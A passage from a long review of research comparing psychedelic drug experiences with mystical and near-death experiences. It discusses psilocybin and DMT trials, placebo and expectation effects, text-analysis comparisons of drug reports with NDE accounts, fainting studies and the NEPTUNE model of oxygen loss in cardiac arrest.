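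Seven people also had episodes of extreme fear, nearly all at the highest dose, and eight had delusions or paranoid thoughts, such as believing that a loved one had died during the session. Five of the seven who felt extreme fear also had a mystical experience in the same trial. One woman called her first session, at 30 milligrams, the worst experience of her life and considered leaving the study. A month later she took 20 milligrams, and she afterwards rated that session the most meaningful and spiritually significant experience she had ever had.

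### When people know what they have taken

The dose trial gives good reason to think that the drug matters, because everyone began each session knowing that the capsule might contain psilocybin. But volunteers can feel a high dose working, and those who have spent hours preparing for a profound experience may then expect one. That expectation could make the experience stronger or change how they describe it.

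Even with the blocking experiments, expectation could have amplified an experience that LSD had started. Holze's volunteers took identical-looking capsules and drinks at every session, so their hopes beforehand can't explain why LSD had so little effect after ketanserin. But ketanserin also removed the early signs of a high dose, and when the volunteers guessed afterwards what they had taken, nobody mistook LSD with ketanserin for a high dose of LSD.

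Olson's team tested what expectation can do without a drug. They invited 33 students in Montreal to a four-hour evening study of creativity. The researchers told the students that they would all receive "iprocin", a fast-acting relative of psilocybin, but gave them a placebo. The room had a DJ, coloured lights and psychedelic paintings. Actors among the participants pretended to feel the drug, and staff in white coats reported false blood pressure readings that seemed to show a rise. A security guard stood at the door, and a psychiatrist was on hand.

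When asked about effects, 61% of the students reported at least one. One saw a painting move and change shape. Another felt waves of intoxication with a "come-down" in between, and later asked where she could get the drug. A few students scored higher on some parts of a questionnaire about altered consciousness than people typically do after moderate or high doses of psilocybin.

But most of the scores were very low, and the average rose from 1.25 to only 3.77 on a scale of 0 to 100. The effects that students described to the experimenter were mostly heaviness, relaxation, tingling and visual changes, and did not include a feeling of unity. The study had no control group, so the party may have caused some of these effects. In the second of the two groups, just before the researchers revealed the truth, only two of the 17 students were sure they had taken a psychedelic, while six were sure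 it was a placebo and nine were uncertain. The experiment therefore shows that expectation can produce some drug-like effects in some people, but falls well short of showing that it can produce the experiences that most of the Johns Hopkins volunteers had.

Olson and colleagues propose a better test, called a balanced placebo design. Some people would expect a psychedelic and others a placebo, and half of each group would get the opposite of what they expected. Comparing all four groups would separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the belief. The difficulty is giving people a psychedelic they believe is a placebo. Olson's team thinks this may be feasible at low doses, but at a dose high enough for a mystical experience, people would soon discover the deception and might be terrified. Colloca and Fava (2024), in *What should constitute a control condition in psychedelic drug trials?*,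 also conclude that the two effects are difficult to separate without suitable controls.

Recent trials have the same problem. In *Mystical but not challenging experiences predict symptom improvement after psilocybin*, a 2026 study of 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, those who had stronger mystical experiences improved more. About half took part in a phase in which everyone knew they were getting psilocybin, and the researchers acknowledge that the others may have guessed what they were given. Mystical experiences aren't consistently linked to improvement across trials. *A scoping review of mystical-type experiences and mood symptom outcomes* (2026) found a link in four of five studies of patients with life-threatening illness and five of eight studies of patients with depression.

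### Why the same drug has different effects

People respond very differently to the same dose. In *DMT and harmala alkaloids*, a small 2025 trial of an oral form of the psychedelic DMT, four people took the same low dose of one formulation. Their scores on the part of the MEQ that covers unity, insight and sacredness ranged from 11% to 95%.

Average results also vary between laboratories. In *Alterations of consciousness and mystical-type experiences after acute LSD in humans* (Liechti et al., 2017), only two of 16 healthy people in Switzerland had a complete mystical experience after taking 200 micrograms of LSD, a high dose. Preparation and setting may explain part of the difference from Johns Hopkins, where volunteers had eight hours of preparatory meetings and all 18 people in the dose trial already took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally.

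The placebo results also suggest that something other than the drug raised scores at Johns Hopkins. The average score after a placebo was below 5% in the Swiss laboratory and 21% at Johns Hopkins, where two of the 18 people counted their placebo session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of the questionnaire.

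A supportive setting doesn't guarantee a mystical experience, however. Liechti's team also analysed results from 11 patients who took LSD as part of psychotherapy, and again only two had a complete mystical experience. Psilocybin and LSD may differ in this respect, or the patients may have differed from the Johns Hopkins volunteers. Nobody in these studies randomly assigned people to different settings, which would be the way to test whether the setting matters.

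Familiarity with the drug may also matter. In *A phase 1 study of a second experience with Group Retreat Psilocybin* (2026), 13 people who had benefited only partly from a first group session took part in a second. The share who had a complete mystical experience rose from 38% to 77%. Some of this rise may be due to how the researchers chose the participants. If people who have stronger experiences tend to benefit more, those who benefited only partly probably had unusually weak first experiences, and most would score higher the second time even if familiarity had no effect.

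### Rabbis, priests and ministers

*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a Johns Hopkins and New York University study of 29 clergy who had never taken a psychedelic. Thirteen had two psilocybin sessions about a month apart, while the other 16 waited for theirs. Six months after screening, the first group reported greater improvements in their religious practice and in their effectiveness as leaders than the second.

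Twenty-four people completed both sessions. Sixteen months later, 23 of them ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and ten called one the most profound experience they had ever had. These rankings are striking because the participants' work involves prayer and worship. But they measure how important the sessions seemed, not how closely the sessions resembled a spontaneous mystical experience.

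The controls were weaker than in the earlier Johns Hopkins trials. The study had no placebo, and those in the waiting group knew they had not yet taken anything. Most participants were Christian and nearly all were white. Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published* reports that the researchers used the phrase "sacred experiences" in recruitment and questionnaires, and that they acknowledge this may have biased the answers. Matthew Johnson, one of the authors, had accused Griffiths of acting as a "spiritual leader" and framing the trial in spiritual terms.

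A Johns Hopkins audit also found that two of the study's funders had worked on it without proper disclosure or management of their conflicts of interest. One of them led the analysis of what participants said in their own words. Another funder is the successor to a charity that aimed to make direct experience of the sacred available to more people. Robert Jesse, who founded that charity, helped design the study.

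These are serious faults in a study that relies almost entirely on participants' own reports of spiritual significance. They cast more doubt on how clergy in general would respond than on whether psilocybin can bring on a mystical experience, because earlier trials of that question used better controls and compared different doses. A priest who volunteers for a study of psilocybin and the sacred is probably not typical of the clergy.

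### A religious vocabulary in the questionnaire

Critics also object that the MEQ describes the drug state in religious terms. Its items cover sacredness and ultimate reality, and *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* quotes the item "Feeling that you experienced eternity or infinity". Someone who, unprompted, would have said only that they lost track of time might agree with this statement when a researcher offers it.

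The questionnaire's history adds to the worry. Pahnke used Stace's account of mysticism, and Stace owed a great deal to James, according to Asterisk's *Mysticism & Empiricism*. James had already counted drug states as mystical, so it isn't very surprising that drug experiences fit a description based partly on his.

The scholar of religion R. C. Zaehner made almost the opposite complaint about Pahnke's original version. Doblin reports that Zaehner thought a religious experience for a Christian must involve an encounter with Christ, and the questionnaire had no category for that. Pahnke had anticipated this objection in his thesis, explaining that he was studying mystical experience, whether or not it was religious. One of his participants, who felt connected with everybody and everything, made a similar distinction. He thought he had explored the depths of his own mind, and called the experience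 psychological.

Doblin himself points out the smaller fault that a few questions were only about losing one's sense of identity. One man on psilocybin temporarily forgot his own name and those of his wife and children. His confusion could have given him a high score on these questions even if he felt no unity.

The highest answer on the rating scale means "more than any other time in my life", according to *Examining mystical experiences as a predictor of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for treatment-resistant depression*. Two people could therefore have equally strong experiences but give different scores because one of them had felt something similar before, so it is risky to compare a nun's scores with a student's.

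These faults cannot explain why scores rose with the dose, because the Johns Hopkins volunteers answered the same questions after every session. The wording affects the name researchers give the state and how many people pass the threshold, but psilocybin clearly changes something that the questions measure.

### Comparing drug experiences with spontaneous ones

Most of the psilocybin participants whom Doblin interviewed had since had mystical experiences in dreams, in prayer, in nature or with other psychedelics, and they thought these were essentially the same as the one on Good Friday. One man compared his Good Friday experience to a vision he had at about the age of nine, when he was so ill that people thought he would die. A figure like Christ came towards him in a light from the sky, and the boy promised to serve if he could live.

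They did notice that the drug experience was more intense and included fear, agony and self-doubt, while the experiences without drugs were mostly peaceful. Only seven people took part in these interviews, and they were recalling an event from about 25 years earlier. But their comparison doesn't depend on a questionnaire score, and it supports the view that psilocybin can induce an experience that people with some knowledge of mystical states recognize as mystical.

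The trials therefore show that a high dose of a classic psychedelic greatly raises the chance of an experience that many people can't distinguish in kind from a spontaneous mystical one. Setting and expectation probably affect how often this happens and seem to shape the content of the experience. During the Good Friday service, one man felt he was living through the life of Christ as far as the tomb, and another heard the voice of his uncle, a minister who had recently died. In the clergy study, a hospital chaplain who had just learned that he would be a father experienced meeting his unborn son.

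The clergy also disagreed about what caused their experiences. Religion News Service reports that some credited God alone, while others pointed to changes in brain chemistry or became convinced that every spiritual experience, with or without a drug, depends on the brain.

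## Drugs that resemble a near-death experience, and how close the match is

The trials of psilocybin and LSD mostly measured mystical experience, which only partly overlaps with near-death experience (NDE). Researchers looking for a closer match to NDEs have concentrated on DMT and ketamine. DMT is a classic psychedelic that takes effect within about a minute of being injected and largely wears off within 20 minutes. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that, in doses too small to make people unconscious, can make them feel detached from their bodies.

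Users of both drugs have often compared the effects to dying, and some researchers suspect that a dying brain releases a similar substance. These two claims need different evidence, because a drug could imitate an NDE perfectly even if NDEs normally have a different cause.

### Thirteen volunteers on DMT

Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *DMT Models the Near-Death Experience*, injected 13 healthy volunteers in London with salt water and, a week later, with DMT. All 13 had taken a psychedelic before. The volunteers didn't know which injection came first, but the researchers did, so the study was only single-blind. The DMT dose ranged from 7 to 20 milligrams because the team was still looking for a suitable amount.

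The volunteers lay back in a dimly lit room with quiet music playing. The effects of DMT peaked after two or three minutes. After they wore off, the volunteers described the experience in an open interview and filled in several questionnaires, including the Greyson scale.

After DMT, all 13 scored at least 7, the cut-off for an NDE. One person also scored 7 after the salt water, so the researchers suggested that the cut-off may be too low. DMT raised the average score on 15 of the 16 questions, and ten of these increases were statistically significant. The increase was not significant for extrasensory perception, scenes from the future, scenes from the past, faster thoughts, or seeing dead or religious figures.

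The researchers then compared these scores with those of 13 people of similar age and sex whose NDEs had occurred in life-threatening situations an average of seven years earlier. Each question is worth up to 2 points.

| Question on the Greyson scale | Average after an NDE | Average after DMT |
|---|---|---|
| Entered an unearthly world | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| Met a mystical being or presence | 0.92 | 1.08 |
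| Peace | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| Brilliant light | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separated from the body | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| Suddenly understood everything | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Saw dead or religious figures | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Scenes from the past | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Border or point of no return | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Total for all 16 questions | 16.0 | 13.3 |

Only the question about a border showed a significant difference, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They concluded that the two states are strikingly similar. But with 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Scores on the four questions about thinking, which include sudden understanding and scenes from the past, differed by 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large but wasn't significant here. The comparison was also slightly biased against DMT,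 because some volunteers had low doses and the researchers admitted people to the NDE group only if they had passed the cut-off.

A purely mystical experience can pass the Greyson cut-off, but the DMT volunteers did not pass on bliss and unity alone. They averaged 5.4 points on the five questions that Greyson classes as mystical, compared with 6.0 for the people who had had NDEs. Without those questions, the volunteers' average would still have been 7.9. Most of the remaining points came from reports of an unearthly world, sharper senses, separation from the body, a mystical being and a light.

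Volunteers who scored higher on questionnaires about absorption or delusional thinking before the sessions tended to report more near-death features after DMT, but neither link is reliable. Absorption also predicted responses to the sham God helmet, and delusional thinking includes beliefs in telepathy or witchcraft. The paper's abstract presents both links as significant, but the link with absorption was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation with delusional thinking fell from 0.61 to 0.19 when the researchers left out one unusual volunteer.

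Because the placebo session always came first, everyone had read the Greyson scale's questions a week before taking DMT, which may have given them some idea of what to expect. The researchers think this is unlikely to have mattered much, since the scale was one of many questionnaires. A more serious problem is that DMT looks more like an NDE on this scale than in looser descriptions. In an earlier series of studies, the psychiatrist Rick Strassman gave DMT to more than 60 people, and only one had an experience that strongly reminded him of an NDE. *An encounter with death* (Michael et al., 2025) reports that this person had also intended to have one. In a 1958 study, researchers put six of 30 DMT experiences in a near-death category. The proportion therefore varies with the judge and the standard, from 100% on the Greyson scale to 20% in the 1958 study and under 2% in Strassman's.

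### Comparing thousands of written reports

A questionnaire can detect only what its authors thought to ask. Martial, Cassol and colleagues (2019), in *Neurochemical models of near-death experiences*, avoided this by comparing what people had written in their own words. They collected 625 accounts of NDEs, averaging about 1,000 words each, and some 15,000 reports from Erowid, a website where drug users describe their experiences. The reports covered 165 substances. The comparison used latent semantic analysis, which treats texts as similar if they use related words about equally often:

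1. The researchers combined all the reports on each drug into one long document, and all the NDE accounts into another. They deleted drug names and words such as "smoke" and "inject", which would have given the drug away.
2. They counted how often each word occurred in each document, and gave more weight to distinctive words. In the simplest version, the weight is the count multiplied by the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of documents that contain the word. A word that occurs 100 times in a document gets a weight of about 69 if half of all the documents contain it, and about 230 if only a tenth do.
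3. They reduced this huge table of words to 20 dimensions, each combining words that tend to occur in the same documents. This allows two documents to match even if one says "doctor" where the other says "surgeon".
4. They calculated how closely the NDE document correlated with the document for each drug.

Ketamine ranked as the closest match to a near-death experience. *Salvia divinorum*, a plant whose active ingredient acts on an opioid receptor, came second, followed by a series of classic psychedelics. DMT was in the top 20, but below peyote, LSD and psilocybin mushrooms. Sedatives and stimulants made up most of the bottom 20.

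Ketamine ranked first largely because its users and people who had NDEs both wrote a lot about perception, the self and the nature of reality. Both groups often used words such as "universe", "consciousness", "memory", "understand" and "fear", but also "door" and "floor". They also both used words about illness, medical treatment and religion. Some of the match may therefore come from the setting, since ketamine is a medical drug and many NDEs happen in hospital.

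The result was fairly stable. Ketamine usually stayed first when the researchers changed the number of dimensions, and when they separated NDEs by cause, by how close the person had come to death or by how pleasant the experience was. The main exception was NDEs during cardiac arrest, which LSD matched about as closely. The researchers also removed hundreds of words about preparing drugs and about addiction, but kept those about illness and religion. Ketamine was still first, but cannabis was now seventh, ahead of psilocybin mushrooms, and DMT was no longer in the top ten. It seems unlikely that cannabis resembles an NDE more closely than DMT does, so the method probably detects something much broader than near-death features.

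Word counts miss much of a report's meaning. A program that ignores word order treats "I saw my body" and "I never saw my body" as almost identical. The researchers note that "fear" can occur in a report that stresses the absence of fear, although they expect the surrounding words to reveal some of the difference. Combining thousands of reports also hides individual experiences. If one ketamine user described leaving the body, another a light and a third a dead grandmother, their combined reports could resemble an NDE that none of them had.

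The reports also have weaknesses. Most Erowid users had no laboratory test to confirm what they had taken, and people typically wrote down their NDEs about two decades later. In 30% of the NDE cases, the person had lost consciousness through anaesthesia or drug use, so drugs may have contributed to some of the NDEs in the comparison.

Greyson, a co-author of the study, later warned against reading too much into shared vocabulary. In *Response to Pascal Michael's "Commentary on After"* (2021), he points out that someone who has watched a war film may use the same words as someone who has been in combat. The analogy is good, but it would apply equally to two people who used the same words about their NDEs, so it isn't an objection specific to comparing drug experiences with NDEs.

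### Does the brain make its own ketamine or DMT?

The neuroscientist Karl Jansen suggested why the effects of ketamine in particular might resemble an NDE. When the brain runs short of oxygen, too much glutamate, a chemical messenger that excites neurons, builds up around them, and the overstimulation can kill them. Glutamate does much of this damage through the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks, so ketamine can protect neurons. Building on a suggestion that Grinspoon and Bakalar made in 1979, Jansen proposed that the brain releases a ketamine-like substance to protect itself in an emergency, and that an NDE is a side effect.

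Nobody has identified a substance in the body that blocks the NMDA receptor during an NDE. Researchers found candidates in animal tissue and called them endopsychosins, but Martial, Cassol and colleagues reported in 2019 that the candidates' molecular structure was still unknown. They are probably complex peptides (chains of amino acids), and until someone works out their structure, it will be very difficult to measure them in a patient or give them to a volunteer. The brain contains other substances that may block the NMDA receptor, such as kynurenic acid, but nobody has measured their levels during an NDE.

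Jansen's critics also objected that people have near-death-like experiences while meditating or falling asleep, when their neurons have enough oxygen. He replied that the mechanism might sometimes start without an emergency. Critics also pointed out that most people who come close to death report nothing, and he answered that many people fail to remember their ketamine experiences too. Both replies are possible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because neither kind of case now counts against it.

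Strassman made a similar proposal about DMT. He thought the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain, might release it at death. One advantage of this hypothesis is that researchers have found DMT in human blood, urine and spinal fluid. Michael and colleagues summarize a 2019 experiment by Dean and colleagues, who found DMT in the cortex of living rats at levels comparable to those of established chemical messengers. When the researchers stopped the rats' hearts, the DMT level rose about sixfold on average. It also rose in rats without a pineal gland, though by less, so the pineal gland can't be the only source.

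The chemist David Nichols argued in 2018 that the body could never produce enough DMT to alter experience. The sixfold rise in DMT in rats weakens this objection but doesn't answer it, because the experiment didn't show that the amount was enough to affect a rat's experience, let alone a person's. Another chemical, serotonin, rose about 250-fold in the frontal cortex of suffocating rats in an experiment described in *Commentary on After* (Michael, 2021). Serotonin acts on the same 5-HT2A receptor as DMT, and large amounts make mice twitch their heads as they do on psychedelics. If serotonin can have psychedelic effects at such levels, a dying brain would not need DMT to produce them.

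The resemblance studies can't show which of these hypotheses is right. The drugs that ranked highest in the comparison of written reports include ketamine, which blocks the NMDA receptor, *Salvia*, which acts on an opioid receptor, and LSD, which activates the 5-HT2A receptor. If three drugs that act so differently can all produce something like an NDE, a resemblance between an NDE and one of them is weak evidence about which chemical, if any, was responsible. Martial's team says that its results neither confirm nor refute any chemical explanation. Testing either hypothesis requires measurements from people who are close to death, which are extremely difficult to make while doctors are trying to save them.

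### Surveys of people who had one experience or both

Sweeney, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences in changing attitudes*, surveyed 3,192 people, far more than the London laboratory could. All of them reported an experience that had changed their beliefs about death. For 933 of them the experience involved no drug, and the rest had taken LSD, psilocybin, DMT or ayahuasca, an Amazonian drink that contains DMT.

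All four drug groups had higher average scores on the Greyson scale than the non-drug group. Converted to points out of 32, the averages were about 19 for DMT, 18 for ayahuasca, 16 for psilocybin, 15 for LSD and 14 for the experiences without drugs. But only 46% of the non-drug group described their experience as near-death. The others reported experiences such as an out-of-body experience (OBE) in other circumstances or being present when a relative died. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how NDEs compare with drug experiences.

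On the individual questions about unearthly worlds, beings and a border, people who had taken DMT or ayahuasca scored higher than the non-drug group, and people who had taken psilocybin or LSD scored lower. DMT therefore seems to come closer to an NDE than the other classic psychedelics do, even though the comparison of written reports ranked it below several of them. Contact with the dead was an exception. On a scale from 0 to 5, the non-drug group averaged 2.3, compared with 1.2 for DMT and about 0.9 for LSD.

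The after-effects were very similar. Nearly nine in ten people in each group, drug and non-drug, said they had become less afraid of death. However, 46% of the non-drug group called their experience the most meaningful of their lives, compared with 25% of the drug group. The researchers had recruited people whose beliefs about death had changed, so these figures can't show how often such experiences have these effects.

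Researchers can reduce the differences between groups by asking people who have had both kinds of experience. Martial, Carhart-Harris and Timmermann found 31 such people through an online survey for *Within-subject comparison of near-death and psychedelic experiences* (2024). Each had had an NDE in a life-threatening situation and compared it with their most intense psychedelic experience. On the NDE-C, the newer 80-point scale from Liège, the NDEs averaged 49 points and the psychedelic experiences 43. All but four of the psychedelic experiences reached the cut-off of 27.

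The psychedelic experiences and the NDEs were most alike in their mystical features, with participants giving similar ratings for unity, bliss, insight and spiritual feeling. They differed more in what people sensed. The psychedelic experiences had far more patterns and images, while the NDEs involved a stronger feeling of having no body. More people also reported a feeling of dying in the NDEs (26, compared with 17 in the psychedelic experiences).

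The researchers used Bayes factors as well as ordinary significance tests. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two assumptions, that the experiences are the same and that they differ, so it can provide evidence for either. The Bayes factor for the life review favoured similarity, with 13 people reporting one in their NDE and 15 in their psychedelic experience. The Bayes factors for reaching a border and for returning from it strongly favoured a difference, but the significance tests, which compared only how many people reported each feature, showed none. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy, but a likely explanation is that many people reported a border in both experiences and rated it stronger in their NDE.

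Participants gave widely varying answers when asked directly how similar the two experiences had been, which is not surprising, as the drugs and the emergencies varied too. Only one participant had chosen a DMT experience and two an ayahuasca experience, so the results apply mainly to LSD and psilocybin. Of the 31 participants, 24 had their NDE first, which may have affected how they interpreted the drug experience, or even the experience itself.

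### What appears when people describe DMT in detail

Questionnaires can make two experiences look alike by describing them in general terms. For example, a person who met their dead father and a person who met a giant mantis could both report that they "met a being". To compare the content itself, Michael and colleagues interviewed people, usually for at least half an hour, immediately after they had inhaled a large dose of DMT. The researchers sorted the content of 36 interviews into themes and looked for the same themes in 34 written accounts of NDEs during a coma caused by lack of oxygen.

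Nearly all the DMT interviews (34 of 36) contained at least one typical NDE feature. But the features were not equally common.

| Theme | DMT interviews | Written NDE accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Entered another world | 100% | 42% |
| Met some kind of being | 100% | 44% |
| Unity | 25% | 9% |
| Bright light | 25% | 74% |
| Met someone who had died | 6% | 27% |
| Life review | 6% | 24% |
| Point of no return | 0% | 9% |
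| Returned or was sent back to life | 0% | 56% |

Even when NDEs and DMT experiences shared a theme, the content often differed. The beings in NDEs were mostly human, and many were family or friends. In 72% of the DMT interviews, the beings were otherworldly creatures, and two people described mantis-like or godlike beings that operated on them or played with them. About half of the DMT users lost all awareness of their bodies, but none described looking down at their own body. In 35% of the NDE accounts, the person had an out-of-body experience, and about half of these people hovered over the scene. A life review in an NDE might be like a film of the person's life, with someone judging it. The only DMT user to report anything similar described it as more of a concept or feeling.

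The DMT data are more detailed than the NDE data. Interviewers asked DMT users about each part of the experience minutes after it ended, while the NDE accounts were unprompted and on average ten years old. People who write down what they remember without being prompted will leave things out, so the true figures for NDEs are probably higher than those in the table. Unity and unearthly worlds may therefore not be rarer in NDEs. But the evidence that encounters with the dead, the life review and the return are more common in NDEs is stronger, because people reported them more often even though nobody had asked about them.

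Michael's team suggests that the context explains some of these differences. People who inhale DMT know that it will wear off in a few minutes, so they have no reason to wonder whether they will be allowed to come back. Someone who wakes up in intensive care has good reason to describe the event as a return. This explanation seems plausible for the border and the return, but less so for dead relatives. DMT users often think about death, and about a fifth of those interviewed felt at some point that they were dying, yet hardly any of them met someone they knew who had died.

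### Does a chemical explanation leave anything out?

In 2021 Michael and Greyson debated what the resemblance means. Michael thought Greyson's book *After* had neglected psychedelic research, and argued in his commentary that the brain's own chemicals probably mediate much of an NDE. He didn't expect one substance to explain everything, and suggested that endorphins might account for the calm, disruption of the temporoparietal junction for the OBE, and psychedelic-like substances for the visions.

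One case that Greyson and Michael discussed was that of Justin, an 18-year-old student who had a terrifying experience on LSD and then collapsed. A friend said that he had stopped breathing. Justin felt that he had left his body and the horror behind, and that love surrounded him. Greyson took this to be an NDE that had interrupted a bad trip. Michael replied that it could have been the next phase of the same trip, since people on psychedelics often go from terror to bliss, or that lack of oxygen could have released chemicals that changed the experience. Justin's account doesn't rule out any of these explanations, which illustrates how little we can infer from the content of an experience when there is more than one possible cause.

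Greyson accepts that natural psychedelic-like substances may play a part in some NDEs, but denies that mediating an experience is the same as causing it. He compares the brain to a musical instrument, which makes sounds only when a musician plays it. He also quotes Jansen, who after 12 years of research came to see ketamine as "just another door to a space" rather than what produces the space. Michael had already conceded part of this, writing that people who believe the brain transmits consciousness can accept all the same chemical findings.

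Greyson's argument is strongest for spontaneous NDEs. Nobody has measured the relevant chemicals during one, so it's still a guess that they cause it. The argument is weaker for induced experiences. In the London study, the same people were injected with salt water and with DMT, and only DMT reliably brought on the effects. DMT caused them in the ordinary sense of the word, just as pressing a key causes an organ to sound even though the key doesn't supply the air. Greyson is really denying that the chemical is the whole explanation.

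His main reason is that he believes some people accurately perceive things during an NDE that they could not have seen or known about, which a hallucination could not explain. If he is right about those cases, a purely chemical explanation of them would be incomplete. But this argument depends on whether the perceptions were accurate, so it is unaffected by how closely a drug experience resembles an NDE.

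### Is the overlap manufactured?

Sam Parnia, a resuscitation researcher, rejects the comparison between drug experiences and NDEs. He and his colleagues prefer the term "recalled experience of death", and they criticized the Liège group's 2025 review of NDEs for treating drug experiences and fainting as similar to NDEs. In *Reply to 'Recalled experiences of death'*, Fritz, Martial and colleagues, who include the Liège group, respond to the charges that researchers have "manufactured" the similarity from superficial overlaps in wording and that the standard scales produce false positives.

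They answer that the software compared entire collections of reports, so nobody picked the matching words by hand. They add that Parnia's group used less rigorous methods to produce its own list of 50 themes. They also say that two experiences can be similar without having the same status, and that there is no evidence that the scales systematically produce false positives.

The first answer shows that they didn't choose words to suit their conclusion. It doesn't show that the similarity is deep, because software can find a superficial overlap as easily as a person can, and cannabis's high rank suggests that it sometimes did. The answer about false positives is too confident. In the London study, one of the 13 volunteers reached the NDE cut-off after an injection of salt water. A single case isn't a systematic error, but Martial and her co-authors on that study thought it might be a reason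 to revise the scale.

Parnia's charge goes too far in the other direction. In the London study, scores rose sharply after DMT even though the questions stayed the same. In interviews, people using their own words also described other worlds, beings and a sense of dying. These similarities are real but mostly general, and they weaken as the descriptions become more specific.

The evidence for ketamine is less detailed. Corazza and Schifano compared 36 ketamine users with 36 people who had had an NDE during a cardiac arrest, and concluded that ketamine can reproduce at least some features of an NDE. According to Michael and colleagues, Corazza's results on the Greyson scale were broadly similar for the two groups, except that seeing a light, encountering dead people or religious figures, and reaching a border were more common in NDEs. Some users may have taken ketamine hundreds of times and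 described the occasion most like an NDE, which would make the match look closer than it usually is.

The table combines these ketamine results with the findings on DMT from London and from Michael's interviews.

| NDE feature | DMT | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Similar | Similar, but some experiences are frightening |
| Leaving the body | Body often disappears, but people rarely see it from outside | Common |
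| Bright light | Similar on the Greyson scale, less common in interviews | Less common |
| Another world | At least as common | Similar |
| Dead or religious figures | Less common | Less common |
| Life review | Less common | No clear difference reported |
| Border or point of no return | Rare or absent | Less common |

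## Fainting, oxygen loss and the brain in cardiac arrest

Electrodes and drugs act on brains with a normal blood supply, but a person whose heart stops loses that supply within seconds. Induced experiences can help explain near-death experiences (NDEs) only if a failing brain creates similar conditions by itself. Researchers have looked for those conditions in volunteers who faint on purpose, in dying animals and in patients during resuscitation.

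### Fainting on purpose

A faint is a short and usually harmless version of what happens in a cardiac arrest. Blood pressure drops, too little blood reaches the brain, and the person collapses. Lying flat restores blood flow to the brain, so they normally wake up within seconds.

In 1994 the neurologist Thomas Lempert and his colleagues made healthy volunteers faint by having them breathe too fast, stand up and then strain while holding their breath. They filmed the faints and questioned the volunteers afterwards. Forty-two people lost consciousness completely, for about 12 seconds on average, and 60% of them reported seeing or hearing things that were not there. Some of these experiences included elements of an NDE, such as a sense of leaving the body.

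In 2024, the Liège group again induced faints in healthy volunteers, this time recording their brain activity with EEG. About a third of those who fainted reached the cut-off for an NDE on the Greyson scale. According to Martial and colleagues, these experiences were accompanied by strong delta and theta waves, the brain's slowest rhythms. Richer experiences were associated with stronger slow waves in regions including the temporoparietal junction (TPJ). Brain activity was also more complex and better connected in people who had these experiences than in those who simply fainted.

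Like fainting, DMT and ketamine strengthen slow brain rhythms. But these rhythms are also common in deep sleep and coma, so they can't be enough to produce an NDE. The study was small, and the volunteers who had experiences may have fainted more or less deeply than the others. Nobody can give volunteers a convincing sham faint, so expectation is hard to rule out.

Spontaneous faints can have similar effects. Mays and Mays describe an earlier Liège study (2014) that compared 140 NDEs during life-threatening comas with 50 near-death-like experiences in safer circumstances, 11 of them during faints. The two groups had similar scores on the Greyson scale. The study included only people who reached the scale's cut-off, so it can't show how often a faint leads to such an experience.

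Pilots can also black out when rapid acceleration drains blood from their heads. A 1990 review by Whinnery and Whinnery covered 500 such episodes. Pilots describe tunnel vision, bright lights, floating and dreamlike scenes. In *Another Day at the Office* (2026), Karo, an Estonian scholar of religion, follows a review by Greyson and two colleagues in arguing that these episodes are fragmentary and confused, whereas NDEs are lucid, structured and meaningful. Karo adds that if lack of oxygen caused NDEs, everyone short of oxygen should have one.

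The contrast with pilots is partly fair. Even Martial and colleagues say that the light and tunnel in an NDE usually involve much more elaborate imagery than the narrowing of vision that lack of oxygen causes. But the fainting studies show that a brief loss of blood flow sometimes leads to a richer experience. The second argument works only against the claim that lack of oxygen is sufficient by itself. People also respond very differently to the same dose of a psychedelic, which doesn't show that the drug has no effect.

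### From failing blood flow to a flood of transmitters

The most detailed attempt to connect oxygen loss with the content of NDEs is NEPTUNE, the model that Martial's group published in 2025. The name stands for Neurophysiological Evolutionary Psychological Theory Understanding Near-Death Experience. It takes cardiac arrest as its standard case and describes a chain of events:

1. Blood flow to the brain falls. Oxygen and glucose run short, and carbon dioxide builds up.
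2. The carbon dioxide combines with water to form carbonic acid. As the brain becomes more acidic, channels in the neurons open and let in sodium, which makes the neurons fire.
3. Without oxygen and glucose, neurons can't make enough ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. The pumps that keep their electric charge stable begin to fail, so the neurons become over-excited. Calcium builds up inside them and makes them release their chemical messengers, or transmitters.
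4. Neurons normally take serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline back in and recycle them or break them down. This also depends on energy and oxygen, so all three accumulate.
5. The excess transmitters act on receptors in many parts of the brain and bring on different features of the experience.

Much of the evidence for this chain comes from rats. In suffocating rats, brain serotonin rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute. Acetylcholine rose much less, which fits the fourth step because the brain can break it down without using ATP.

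The fifth step assigns particular features to particular transmitters.

| Feature | Proposed cause | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Deep peace | Serotonin at 5-HT1A receptors, endorphins, GABA | These receptors help moderate anxiety; endorphins rose in dogs that died without anaesthesia |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin at 5-HT2A receptors, dopamine | Classic psychedelics activate 5-HT2A receptors |
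| Feeling that it was more than real | Dopamine | Dopamine may make trivial things seem important in schizophrenia |
| Detachment from oneself | Glutamate, tentatively | Ketamine also over-excites neurons in the cortex |
| Lasting memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine, glutamate | All three help the brain form memories |

The model could also explain why ketamine experiences resemble NDEs without supposing that the brain makes its own ketamine. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors on neurons that inhibit others, which allows those other neurons to fire more. When oxygen runs out, so much glutamate floods the cortex that it overwhelms the same inhibition. The effects may therefore be similar, even though ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor and glutamate activates it. Martial and colleagues add that blocking this receptor should impair memory, whereas people remember NDEs for decades.

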